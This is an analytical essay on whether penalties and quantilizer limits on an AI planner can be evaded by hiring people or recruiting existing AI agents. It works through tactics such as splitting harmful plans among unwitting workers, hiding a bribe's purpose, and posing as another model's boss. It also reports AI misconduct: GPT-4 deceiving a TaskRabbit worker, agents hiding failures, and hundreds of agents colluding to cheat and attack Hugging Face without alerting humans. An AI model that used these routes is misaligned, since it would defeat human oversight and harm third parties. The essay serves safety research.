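### Many ordinary hires

If a planner negotiates a thousand contracts and quantilizes each one separately, with the chance of a harmful hire capped at 0.18% per contract, it could make up to 1.8 harmful hires in expectation. If the decisions are independent and each one reaches the cap, the chance of at least one harmful hire is about 83%.

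This is still only ten times the managers' own total, which would be 0.18 harmful hires over a thousand contracts. The limit fails more seriously when the harm comes from a combination of hires. Suppose a burglary needs a certain guard on the night shift and a certain driver outside, and the base probability of hiring each is 1%. A manager who makes the two choices independently hires both 0.01% of the time. A planner that quantilizes each choice at q = 0.1 may hire each of them 10% of the time and both 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as the manager. With three people, the factor could be a thousand.

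Steps that are each common can form a plan that no person would adopt. In the contract example, a manager who hires 18% of the time would hire in ten decisions in a row about once in 28 million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the agent-creation penalty hires in all ten every time. Without the penalty it does so about 11% of the time, so here the penalty makes the quantilizer act less like a manager.

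In an extreme example that involves no hiring, a trading system buys or sells one share each minute, and either choice has a base probability of one half. Another computer records 0 for each purchase and 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. The right series of trades would write and launch a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as it was in the base distribution, but the whole series was almost impossible under that distribution. A planner could split a job among couriers in the same way, so that each carries an innocent part to the same address.

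One remedy is to quantilize whole sequences of decisions instead of single ones, but this gives up most of the benefit of quantilizing. With q = 0.1, the planner would hire in all ten decisions at most once in 2.8 million attempts, and would hire both the guard and the driver at most 0.1% of the time. But over a thousand contracts, with the penalty in place, the best tenth of the managers' possible sequences averages about 58 points per contract, compared with 57 for copying the managers outright and 90 for quantilizing each contract separately. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a long sequence, so even the best tenth scores close to the average. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly when decisions are repeated.

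A quantilizer controls a very large plan more easily if the plan comes as a single decision. No manager has ever hired 100,000 brokers in an afternoon, so that plan has a base probability of zero or nearly zero, and a quantilizer almost never adopts it. But a planner that runs as many copies, or works very quickly, could make 100,000 separate decisions to hire one broker, each of them ordinary. The combined effect of these decisions also can't be predicted from the records. If the planner hires every broker in the city, the supplier has nobody to represent it, which doesn't happen when a manager hires one.

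### Does a recruit have to be mild?

A quantilizer's limit does not extend to a broker it hires. The quantilizer may choose its own plan mildly and still hand the negotiation to someone who will do anything for the commission. This is the same as the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer, except that the stronger optimizer already exists.

One argument that a quantilizer is safe here too rests on a different view of its cost guarantee. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) treats the planner's score as an estimate of a plan's true value. It assumes that the estimate's average error over the base distribution stays within a limit, though the estimate may be badly wrong about particular plans. If a high-scoring plan sets another optimizer to work and the true outcome is terrible, the estimate is very wrong about that plan. Such a plan must be rare in the base distribution,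 because a common one would raise the average error above the limit, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it.

When the average error is at most half a point, a plan that does 1,000 points of hidden damage has a base probability of at most 0.0005, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 0.5% of the time. The argument still works for a plan with several steps if the planner draws each step from the quantilized distribution over whole plans, given the steps it has already taken. It doesn't work if the planner quantilizes each step separately, as the guard and the driver illustrate.

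This argument applies whether the planner built the other optimizer, hired it or talked it into helping. If the assumption holds, the gap in the agent-creation penalty does not matter much for a quantilizer.

But the assumption is strong when applied to recruitment. Managers hire brokers 18% of the time, so if the average error over all plans is half a point, the average error over the hiring plans can be at most 2.8 points. The assumption therefore implies that ordinary hiring is nearly harmless, which is what was in doubt. That may well be true of managers who hire brokers, but to check it for the planner, designers would have to try out plans from the base distribution many times, including the most dangerous ones.

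A simple model of human conduct may also fail to distinguish plans that use a powerful optimizer from plans that don't. Most of the top-scoring plans could then be ones that use such an optimizer. This failure seems at least as likely when a plan recruits an agent as when it builds one, because an advertisement for a broker reads the same whether a cautious person or a ruthless one answers it.

Suppose the planner can tell ruthless brokers from mild ones, and one hiring plan in ten uses ruthless brokers, who bring in 95 points instead of 90. Managers would hire ruthless brokers 1.8% of the time. With the penalty and q = 0.1, the planner hires them 18% of the time, and with q = 0.01 it hires them every time. The limit only restricts how far the planner can depart from the managers' habits to get a higher score, and does not favor mild recruits over ruthless ones.

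This is weaker than reflective stability in Arbital's sense, because in most of its decisions a quantilizer may hand its work to people who choose very differently than it does. The argument limits only the expected damage, and only if the managers' ordinary hires are about as safe when the planner makes them.

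## Is a hired person as risky as a newly built optimizer?

A newly built optimizer pursues whatever goal its builder gave it, while a hired broker has her own plans, a conscience and perhaps a professional license to lose, and she can refuse. If these differences make her much safer than the machine, designers could deliberately leave hiring out of an agent-creation penalty. Economists have studied hired workers for decades, mostly because of the problems they cause for employers. Some of those problems protect other people when the employer is a planner with a harmful plan.

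### Principals and delegates

Principal-agent theory is about a principal who wants something done and a delegate who does it. (Economists call the delegate the agent, which would be confusing here.) *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) explains that difficulties arise because the delegate's goals differ from the principal's and the delegate knows things the principal doesn't. Before they agree on terms, the principal can't be sure what the delegate is like, which is the problem of hidden information. Afterwards, the principal can't see everything the delegate does, which is the problem of hidden action. The usual remedies are to screen applicants, monitor the work and pay by results.

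Most writing on AI treats the AI system as the delegate. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asks how people can control AI assistants that know more than their users, have wide discretion and may not be loyal. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that AI systems can also delegate to people or to each other, but that researchers have mostly discussed people delegating to AI.

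Some of these concerns are reversed when the principal is a planner. Kolt wants delegates to be loyal, but no one should want a dangerous planner to have a perfectly loyal delegate. The speed and scale that make an AI system hard for people to supervise would also help a planner supervise people.

### What a conscience costs the planner

Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner hires a broker to get a supplier's signature. She could earn 50 elsewhere, and working hard is as bad for her as losing 20. The supplier signs 80% of the time if she works hard and 40% of the time if she doesn't. The planner sees only whether the supplier signs, so it offers a base wage w and a bonus b for a signature. The broker is risk-neutral, meaning she cares about her average pay and not how much it varies.

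She works hard only if that leaves her at least as well off as taking it easy:

w + 0.8b − 20 ≥ w + 0.4b, so b ≥ 50

She takes the job only if it is at least as good as her other offer:

w + 0.8b − 20 ≥ 50, so w ≥ 30 when b = 50

Her expected pay is 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 70, which just covers the 50 she gave up and the 20 of effort. Hidden action costs the planner nothing extra in this case. If she disliked uncertain pay, she would want an average of more than 70 to accept a wage that might be 30 or 80, and the planner would get no extra work in return. Economists count that extra pay as part of the loss that remains even under the best available contract.

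The bonus also has to grow when effort barely affects the result. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who check an AI assistant's output, where the final answer is wrong only if the assistant errs and the worker misses it. Suppose the assistant errs 1% of the time, and careful checking costs the worker 20 and catches every error, while careless checking catches none. Care then raises the success rate by one percentage point, so the bonus has to be 20 / 0.01 = 2,000. Most principals would settle for careless checking, which makes a hired checker less likely to act as a brake.

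Now suppose that getting the signature means bribing the supplier's manager, and that the broker would need another 100 to overcome her reluctance. She bears that cost only if she offers the bribe. Doing the job now costs her 120 instead of 20, so the bonus must be at least 120 / 0.4 = 300.

| Job | Bonus | Base wage | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Bribery, any base wage allowed | 300 | −70 | 170 |
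| Bribery, base wage can't be negative | 300 | 0 | 240 |
| Bribery, but she doesn't know | 50 | 30 | 70 |

With a base wage of −70, the broker pays the planner 70 up front for a chance at the bonus, and few people would accept such terms. If the base wage can't go below zero, her expected pay rises to 240, which leaves her 70 better off than her other job would, after accounting for her effort and guilt. The planner could save that 70 by watching her closely, which would let it pay a flat 170 on condition that she delivers the bribe.

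Her reluctance doesn't rule the bribe out. The planner could hire her for 50 and accept a 40% chance of a signature. Paying for honest effort is better than that once a signature is worth more than 50 to the planner. Paying for bribery is better once the signature is worth more than 300, or 475 if the base wage can't be negative. Reluctance like hers prevents bribery over small contracts, but a planner that values the signature at 10,000 will pay for it. Some people would refuse at any price, so no finite figure for reluctance describes them.

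In the last row, the broker believes that the envelope contains only the contract. She has no reason to be reluctant, so her expected pay falls back to 70. Keeping her ignorant saves the planner 100 or 170, which gives it a reason to hide the purpose of the work even if it has no preference for deceit.

### Reasons to exempt people

The best argument for exempting people is that the planner doesn't choose their values. It can build a machine that pursues its goal as strongly as it does, without payment or persuasion. But it has to win people over one at a time. They can refuse at the start, quit when they find out more, or tell an employer or the police, and they are legally accountable for what they do.

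A hired person has only human abilities. Banks, courts and auditors have long dealt with dishonest brokers, but a new optimizer might do things that none of them is prepared for.

Penalizing the planner for hiring could even remove a safeguard, because the people it hires might notice what it is doing. If it needs twenty people to carry out a harmful plan, any of them might object. Designers would probably prefer a planner that depends on people to one that has learned to do without them.

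All this assumes that people do refuse, and there is some experimental evidence that they do.

### Requests to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine delegates in a die-rolling game. A participant sees ten die rolls, reports them, and earns one cent for each point reported, so reporting ten sixes earns 60 cents whatever the die showed. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a delegate who would report for them. They then recruited 975 others to act as the human delegates, with a bonus for following the instructions, and gave the same task to GPT-4.

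Human and machine delegates both nearly always complied with requests for honesty. When told to cheat fully, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, so the wording didn't cause it.

A second game in Köbis and colleagues involved tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human delegates complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61% of the time. But people were no more likely than GPT-4 to stay fully honest in this game, as 35% of each declared everything. People complied less often because 39% of them declared part of the income, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

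Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by moral cost, which the human delegates bear and the machines don't. The broker's 100 is the same kind of cost. The experiments don't show how large this cost is, because the stakes were tiny, and someone who refuses to lie for a small bonus might do it for a month's rent. The instructions also came from humans. Delegates might be more willing to refuse a machine, or they might find it easier to obey one without asking questions.

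Even if the 42% figure carried over to serious wrongdoing, the protection would depend on how many helpers a plan needs. A planner that needs only one willing person can keep asking. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten agrees is 99.6% at the 42% rate and 95% at the tax game's 26%.

A plan that needs ten people who all know its purpose is much harder to staff. If 42% of those asked agree, the planner has to ask about 24 people on average, and about 14 of them refuse. If one refuser in ten tells someone, there is about a 73% chance that at least one does so before the team is complete. Conscience therefore does little to prevent a job that needs only one person, but it is a fairly strong obstacle to a conspiracy if the members know they are in one.

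### Ways around a refusal

The planner can divide the work so that the people it hires don't know what the work is for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI systems that break a criminal goal into small tasks and hire a different person for each. Every task may be legal and look ordinary. Krook argues that many of these workers would be what criminal law calls "innocent agents", people who help to commit a crime without knowing it. They have consciences, but nothing they see gives them a reason to refuse.

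Dividing the work can also hurt the planner. Suppose it splits the bribery into three innocent-looking parts, pays 70 for each, and needs all three to succeed. If each part succeeds 80% of the time, the whole plan succeeds only 51% of the time, and the total pay is 210. The single broker who knew everything succeeded 80% of the time for 170 or 240. But if the parts are simple errands that succeed 95% of the time, the plan succeeds 86% of the time, and the planner does better by not telling the people it hires about the bribery.

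A worker can also be partly ignorant. Krook notes that some workers may suspect a crime and decide not to ask. If the broker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the envelope holds a bribe, and her reluctance shrinks in proportion, it falls from 100 to 10 and her expected pay is 80, only slightly more than if she suspected nothing.

The argument that hiring people doesn't make them stronger holds for each broker, but not necessarily for ten thousand brokers working to one plan. Human organizations are limited by the number of workers one manager can handle, which management researchers call the span of control. A planner that can read every message and check every delivery might handle far more. Tomašev and colleagues point out that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns tasks, sets targets and enforces rules for human workers.

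Even one recruit may give the planner something it could not have built. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a system can buy physical presence, social influence or access that depends on someone's identity. A security guard with a key is no more capable than other people, but the key may be more useful to a planner that runs on a server than another copy of itself.

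Differences in values also matter less when a job is narrow. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when it makes sense to delegate to someone whose values differ from one's own. Delegating every possible decision requires nearly perfect agreement, but delegating a particular kind of decision can be sensible despite considerable disagreement, if the delegate knows more or can do more. For example, people hire financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay. The paper is about humans delegating to AIs, but the same reasoning applies when an AI planner hires a human. The planner can use a courier who doesn't share its goals, as long as the courier delivers its parcels.

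Persuasion deals with values more directly. Krook observes that AI agents have the same ability to persuade as chatbots and can also offer money. In the honest version of the broker's job, suppose the planner persuades the broker to care about the signature enough to give up 50 of her own money for it. She then works hard without a bonus, because effort raises the chance of getting the signature by 40 percentage points, which is worth 20 to her and covers the effort's cost of 20. Her expected pay falls from 70 to 30. If she comes to value the signature at 87.5, she will work for no pay. At that point, for this job, she looks a lot like the machine the planner could have built.

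Desperation is another reason some people are cheaper to hire. A broker with no other job offer will take the bribery job for less if the base wage can be negative. Her expected pay then falls from 170 to 120, because the planner no longer has to match the 50 that another job would have given her. If the base wage can't be negative, having no other offer changes nothing, because the planner still has to pay the bonus of 300 to get her to deliver the bribe, and that already left her better off than in her old job. Needing the money more does lower her pay, even though she feels as guilty as anyone else would. If each unit of pay is worth twice as much to her, the 120 of effort and reluctance is worth only 60 in pay, so the bonus falls to 150 and her expected pay to 120.

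The planner can also look for people who don't feel guilty about cheating. In an extra study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose a delegate based on records of past die-roll reports, and they preferred dishonest delegates. A planner that hires on results might do the same without asking anyone to cheat. Economists recommend this kind of screening as a remedy for hidden information, but here it selects the people least restrained by guilt.

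A hired person may also pass the job to a machine. When participants in the die-roll experiments reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated to a simple program by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let them get the program to cheat without telling it to. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that older research found that delegation between people can also lead to more selfish behavior and cheating. A broker who would never offer a bribe herself might tell her AI assistant to "get this signed by Friday", which would remove most of the protection that came from hiring a person.

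### Recruited AI systems

The penalty exempts an AI system that is already running, just as it exempts the broker, but much of the case for exempting her doesn't apply to the system. It doesn't feel guilt over a bribe or fear prison, and it may be far more capable than any person. In the contract example, the rented negotiator was identical to the one the planner would have built, so the fact that brokers are human is no defense of renting it.

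Recruited systems can still have safeguards. A developer other than the planner trained them, often to refuse harmful requests, and their owners may keep logs. In principle, a well-trained system could refuse more reliably than people do. In the die-roll game, however, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues then tested several warnings. The most effective across all four models was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions. That safeguard would be hard to rely on here, because the planner would be writing the instructions.

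Those models are old now, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for current ones. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) found, however, that compliance with a harmful request depended on the model and on how the request reached it.

Other recent tests suggest that an AI recruiter could exploit this. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked running AI agents they didn't own to run commands, transfer data and hand over private email. The agents complied with most requests, including disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that a model in a lower-status role was more likely to comply with an unsafe request from another model. A planner could therefore get more of its requests accepted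 by posing as the other model's boss.

In research on organizations, a "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for current AI systems, this zone includes roughly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. If one system passes a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third, the chain can serve a harmful purpose even though each system handles a request that looks acceptable. Krook describes the same division of work, but AI recruits may be less likely than people to question what their task is for.

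Copies of one model also tend to refuse or comply together, so if the model reliably refuses a request, asking ten copies will get ten refusals. The planner can then reword the request and try again, and the earlier refusals may have no consequences for it unless someone is reading the logs. Asking ten human brokers gives the planner more chances to find someone willing, but any of them might report it.

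Recruited AI agents cause their principals some of the same problems that hired people do. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) expects AI systems to hand more and more tasks to each other in open markets. It models a delegate that privately chooses which model to use and how much effort to make, so the principal has to account for those hidden choices when setting the delegate's pay. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used AI agents and found that all of them sometimes hid failures or reported work they hadn't done.

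Economists call these hidden actions, and they would cost a planner money. They protect other people only by accident. A broker who won't deliver a bribe withholds only the harmful part of the job, whereas an agent that fakes its reports may be as likely to skip a safety check as the bribe. Designers who exempt hiring from the penalty because people have consciences would need another reason to exempt the rented negotiator.

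## What has happened when AI systems hired or recruited others?

AI systems have hired people, changed people's minds and recruited each other. Most of the hiring has been small in scale and usually directed by a person. The largest case involved only AI agents. In July 2026, about 700 of them joined an attack on another company's computers, although no person had told them to.

A penalty on creating agents is meant for a system that chooses its own means, so a case in which someone told the AI to hire is weaker evidence than one in which the AI had the idea itself. What the recruits knew also matters, because people can only refuse to help with a harmful plan if they know about it.

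### Hiring people

The best-known early case was a test in 2023, before the release of GPT-4. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers set the goal and helped with some of the steps, and the worker didn't know that the client was an AI.

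RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. Workers list their skills, location and rates. An AI agent or a person posts a task, sets a budget and says what proof of completion the worker must send. The jobs include walking dogs and describing the taste of food, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026).

RentAHuman reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of its launch, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). By July it claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, lists more than 787,000 profiles. If these figures all count the same thing, about two-thirds of the sign-ups came in the first two weeks.

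Jobs are much scarcer, and AI systems post few of them. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) reports an analysis of 779 offers, which found that people had created about 87% of them. In one of the better-known jobs, someone earned $70 for standing in the center of Budapest for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them. A Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the job to see how the site worked. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) calls the platform's success symbolic for now.

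Reporters who looked for work on RentAHuman had little success. Reece Rogers of WIRED, whose account also ran as Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), earned nothing in two days. No agent contacted him even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. An AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He also tried to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. Every task he found was advertising for AI startups. Two other users who spoke to devby, a technology news site, also had poor prospects.

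In most of these cases, a person or company chose the goal and an AI agent at most handled the hiring. According to JURIST, the agents on the site usually work for a company or a developer. Adi may have persisted on its own or because its instructions told it to, but the delivery was clearly a publicity stunt for its owner.

An AI that ran a business and employed staff would be a better test, because it would have to decide for itself when to hire. RentAHuman's company profile at Y Combinator, the startup investor, mentions an experimental laundromat managed by an AI. The company hopes to learn from it how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from mistakes. People set up the laundromat and chose its purpose, and the description comes from a company that sells hiring services to AI agents. The profile shows that someone is trying the arrangement, but as *From Language Models to World-Acting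 Systems* points out, the existence of such a product isn't evidence that it works reliably.

### A study of 303 posted tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. They each read every task and independently judged whether it raised a security concern. They discussed the 24 tasks they disagreed about and left out any they still couldn't agree on. They then sorted the remaining tasks into six kinds of abuse.

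| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking on places or people | 12 | Phone a public library and report the answers |
| Account fraud | 8 | Open email accounts in bulk for $12–15 each |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, with places for 500 workers |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | Go to job interviews under another person's profile for $60 an hour |
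| Help with login codes | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes for $60 |

These add up to 35 tasks, or about 12% of the total. Elsewhere the paper counts 51 abusive tasks, which would be 17%, so the share is uncertain. The first category is also broad. It includes both a request for photographs of a glacier with the location attached, which could be innocent, and a request to find and approach a named person in San Francisco.

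Of the 303 tasks, 204 came through the website and 99 (32.7%) came through channels built for software. The share posted by AI agents could be higher or lower than 32.7%, because a person can also use the software channels and an AI agent can operate a web browser. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. That is too fast for someone typing each one, but a person could have written a script to do it.

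A few tasks look more like an AI's own decision. An agent called Clawdia wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, posting under the name Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." The case most relevant to the penalty is an account called Cursor Agent, which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. If an AI coding assistant posted them unprompted, it chose to hire people for part of its own job, perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out a person behind any of these accounts.

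The workers were even less able to tell whether a person or a machine had posted a task. The site labeled each task by type of poster, and 300 of the 303 labels read "human", including those on all 99 tasks that came through the software channels. A worker unwilling to take orders from a machine had no way of knowing which tasks to refuse. The same problem could affect the later finding that people created 87% of offers, if that analysis relied on the site's labels.

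Suspicious tasks still attracted applicants. The typical task drew 29 applications, but one for opening email accounts drew 87 and the request for help with login codes drew 79. The login code task paid $60, compared with a median of $25 across the site, which may explain some of the interest. Applying is easier than doing the job, and some applicants might have backed out once they learned more.

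Few of them got the chance, because posters had filled only 0.8% to 2.4% of the 12,049 places for workers, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Some posters may have got the work for free. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. A planner that left people unpaid like this could recruit them for even less than the wages in the broker example, at least until they stopped applying.

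Mehta and Deshkumar also tried seven simple screening rules, which looked for things like requests to open accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 tasks, only one of which the researchers had labeled harmless. They wrote the rules after labeling the tasks and tested them on the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially if posters knew about them. Still, rules like these can catch harmful hiring whether or not the worker is a new agent.

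### Persuading people

A planner can also recruit people by changing their minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and several hundred political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people about 16 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale, and about 26 points if they had initially disagreed. After conversations with GPT-4o, more than a third of the change remained a month later.

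These are large effects for a single conversation. The most persuasive models gave people a lot of information but tended to be less accurate. However, the researchers had told the models to persuade, and the participants had signed up for a study. The experiments also measured opinions, whereas recruitment means getting someone to act. Moving a person's answer to a survey question by 16 points is much less than getting them to work for a planner without pay, as the warehouse manager does.

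Some users have gone further than that for an AI system. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, upsetting many users who had grown attached to the model. The company brought it back for paying customers within days. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users campaigned against the decision with petitions and posts under the slogan "keep4o".

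The users seem to have chosen this goal themselves. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned the campaign or set out to recruit anyone for it. A chatbot might give a sad answer when asked how it feels about being retired, but that is very different from planning to stay in service. The users also knew they were defending an AI, while most people on RentAHuman couldn't know whether their employer was one.

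The campaign still matters for the penalty because it shows that a system can gain supporters without asking for them. A planner that foresaw this could be pleasant to its users and let them decide on their own to support it. Even a penalty that covered recruitment might miss such a plan, since the planner wouldn't need to make any requests.

### AI agents that recruited each other

Companies have begun to build markets where AI agents hire other AI agents. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes one that a cryptocurrency exchange announced in June 2026, where agents can make small payments and build reputations without human involvement. In July, agents at OpenAI recruited each other on a large scale without a market, payment, or OpenAI's permission.

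The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages the agents sent each other.

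OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on computer-security exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and solve its exercise in one particular way, but perhaps 30–40% of the exercises could not be solved that way. Agents with those exercises started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents. On July 8, one agent posted a request for help. More than 50 agents were taking part within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by July 13.

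The agents soon began to organize. The agent that had posted the first request gave its notes to another that had the same exercise and more time left. The second agent reasoned that it should delegate rather than do everything itself, and it sent out hundreds of assignments. Many recipients passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

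Some agents worked as recruiters. They looked for agents that were running out of time and asked them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own exercises but might produce useful information for everyone else. One recruit agreed, then tried to put it off. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the recruit seems to have gone through with the experiment. The recruiters had nothing to pay with, so they relied on argument and pressure.

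The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, grew out of this effort to cheat. The agents hoped to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises. They wrongly believed that OpenAI used an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the message board during the main wave, more than 90% joined quickly.

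Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons 100 of these agents gave for joining. Each agent could give several. Ninety-seven were interested in how the scoring worked, and 89 hoped to find solutions to exercises or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most of the recruits therefore didn't need an order to join, because they saw a project that served their own goal and that many other agents were already working on.

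### What the recruits knew

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it was out of scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another kept going but limited what it would do. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

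None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it but didn't look for one.

About 700 agents joined, and no human learned of it from any of them. People would probably have behaved differently. In the earlier calculation, someone would probably have reported a planner before it found ten knowing accomplices.

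But these weren't 700 independent decisions. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If one copy was willing to join, the others probably were too. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might have made them readier to accept assignments from each other. A group of unrelated systems might have produced more refusals. (Whether a crowd of near-identical agents counts as many agents or one is a separate problem.)

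The findings about motives are also less certain than the numbers make them look. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They caught it making mistakes, and thought it might have described the agents' reasoning too charitably. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. There is much stronger evidence that agents meant to be isolated from each other formed a large group, and that most of its active members joined the attack.

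OpenAI set each agent's exercise and the rules for solving it, but the agents chose the attack themselves, so this is the closest case on record to the one a penalty's designers should worry about. If a planner had organized the attack under a penalty of 60 points for each new agent, launching 700 agents of its own would have incurred a penalty of 42,000 points, while recruiting 700 that OpenAI had already launched would have added nothing to the penalty. Some recruits ended their own runs early, so for a while the plan might have left fewer agents running than if the planner had done nothing.

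Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack using analysis agents, which often launched large numbers of subagents to help read the transcripts. A planner that investigated it the same way would have incurred a penalty for launching the subagents.

### Would a penalty increase recruitment?

None of these systems faced a penalty for creating agents. The people who posted on RentAHuman needed physical work done, so building an agent wasn't an option for them. The July agents recruited others that were already running nearby. These cases show that recruitment can require few resources and, between AI agents, happen very fast, but they don't show that a planner would recruit because a penalty discouraged it from building new agents.

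Whether it would do so depends partly on how useful the recruits are. In the contract example, hiring was worth 90 points and working alone only 50, so the penalty pushed the planner into hiring. Rogers's two days of missed meetings suggest that hiring people through an AI agent can currently be worth much less than that. If it were worth 45, a penalty of 60 would leave working alone as the best option, as the penalty's designers wanted. That would last only until the hiring sites improved. The penalty would also do nothing about recruited AI systems, which in July did things that the investigators doubt a single agent could have done.

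The record also doesn't show how often AI systems recruit when they have the chance. People report the striking cases, but nobody counts the agents that could have hired someone but did the job themselves. Even in July, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part in the message board, and many of the others may never have found it.

Researchers could test the penalty's effect directly by giving an AI system a set of jobs, with one tool for launching new agents and another for hiring existing ones, and then running the same jobs again with a penalty on the first tool. Suppose that without the penalty the system builds helpers for 600 jobs out of 1,000, hires for 200 and works alone on 200. The gap is serious if the penalty shifts most of the 600 to hiring, and matters much less if it shifts most of them to working alone. The loophole-seeking that Liu and colleagues found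 in simulated regulations makes a shift to hiring seem likely, but nobody appears to have tested hiring as the loophole.

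## Should directing an existing agent count, and how could direction be measured?

Suppose a planner builds a negotiating program and sells it to a rival, who uses it to bargain against the planner. The planner also rents an identical program, built by another company, to negotiate its own contracts. The penalty on creating agents applies to the program the planner sold, even though it works against the planner, but not to the rented one that works for it.

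If designers worry about agents that carry on the planner's task, they have a reason to penalize directing an existing agent as well as creating a new one. What matters is whose goal an agent's work serves, and knowing who made the agent doesn't settle that. Parents, for example, make children who grow up to pursue their own goals. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point in a footnote about cloning: a cloned human being would be an autonomous agent, and the original wouldn't be responsible for what the clone did.

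The goal can matter even when nothing else differs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge helps the person if the agent gives it because their vital signs suggest a health risk, but the same nudge may be exploitation if it is mainly meant to satisfy an insurer's rules about behavior.

There is still a reason to penalize creation. A new optimizer adds to the total amount of optimizing in the world, whereas a hired broker already existed and gives up other work to take the job. Designers could penalize both creation and direction. Direction is harder to measure, because nearly everything useful an AI system does for people changes what they do. The measure would have to distinguish organizing a conspiracy from serving someone a cup of coffee.

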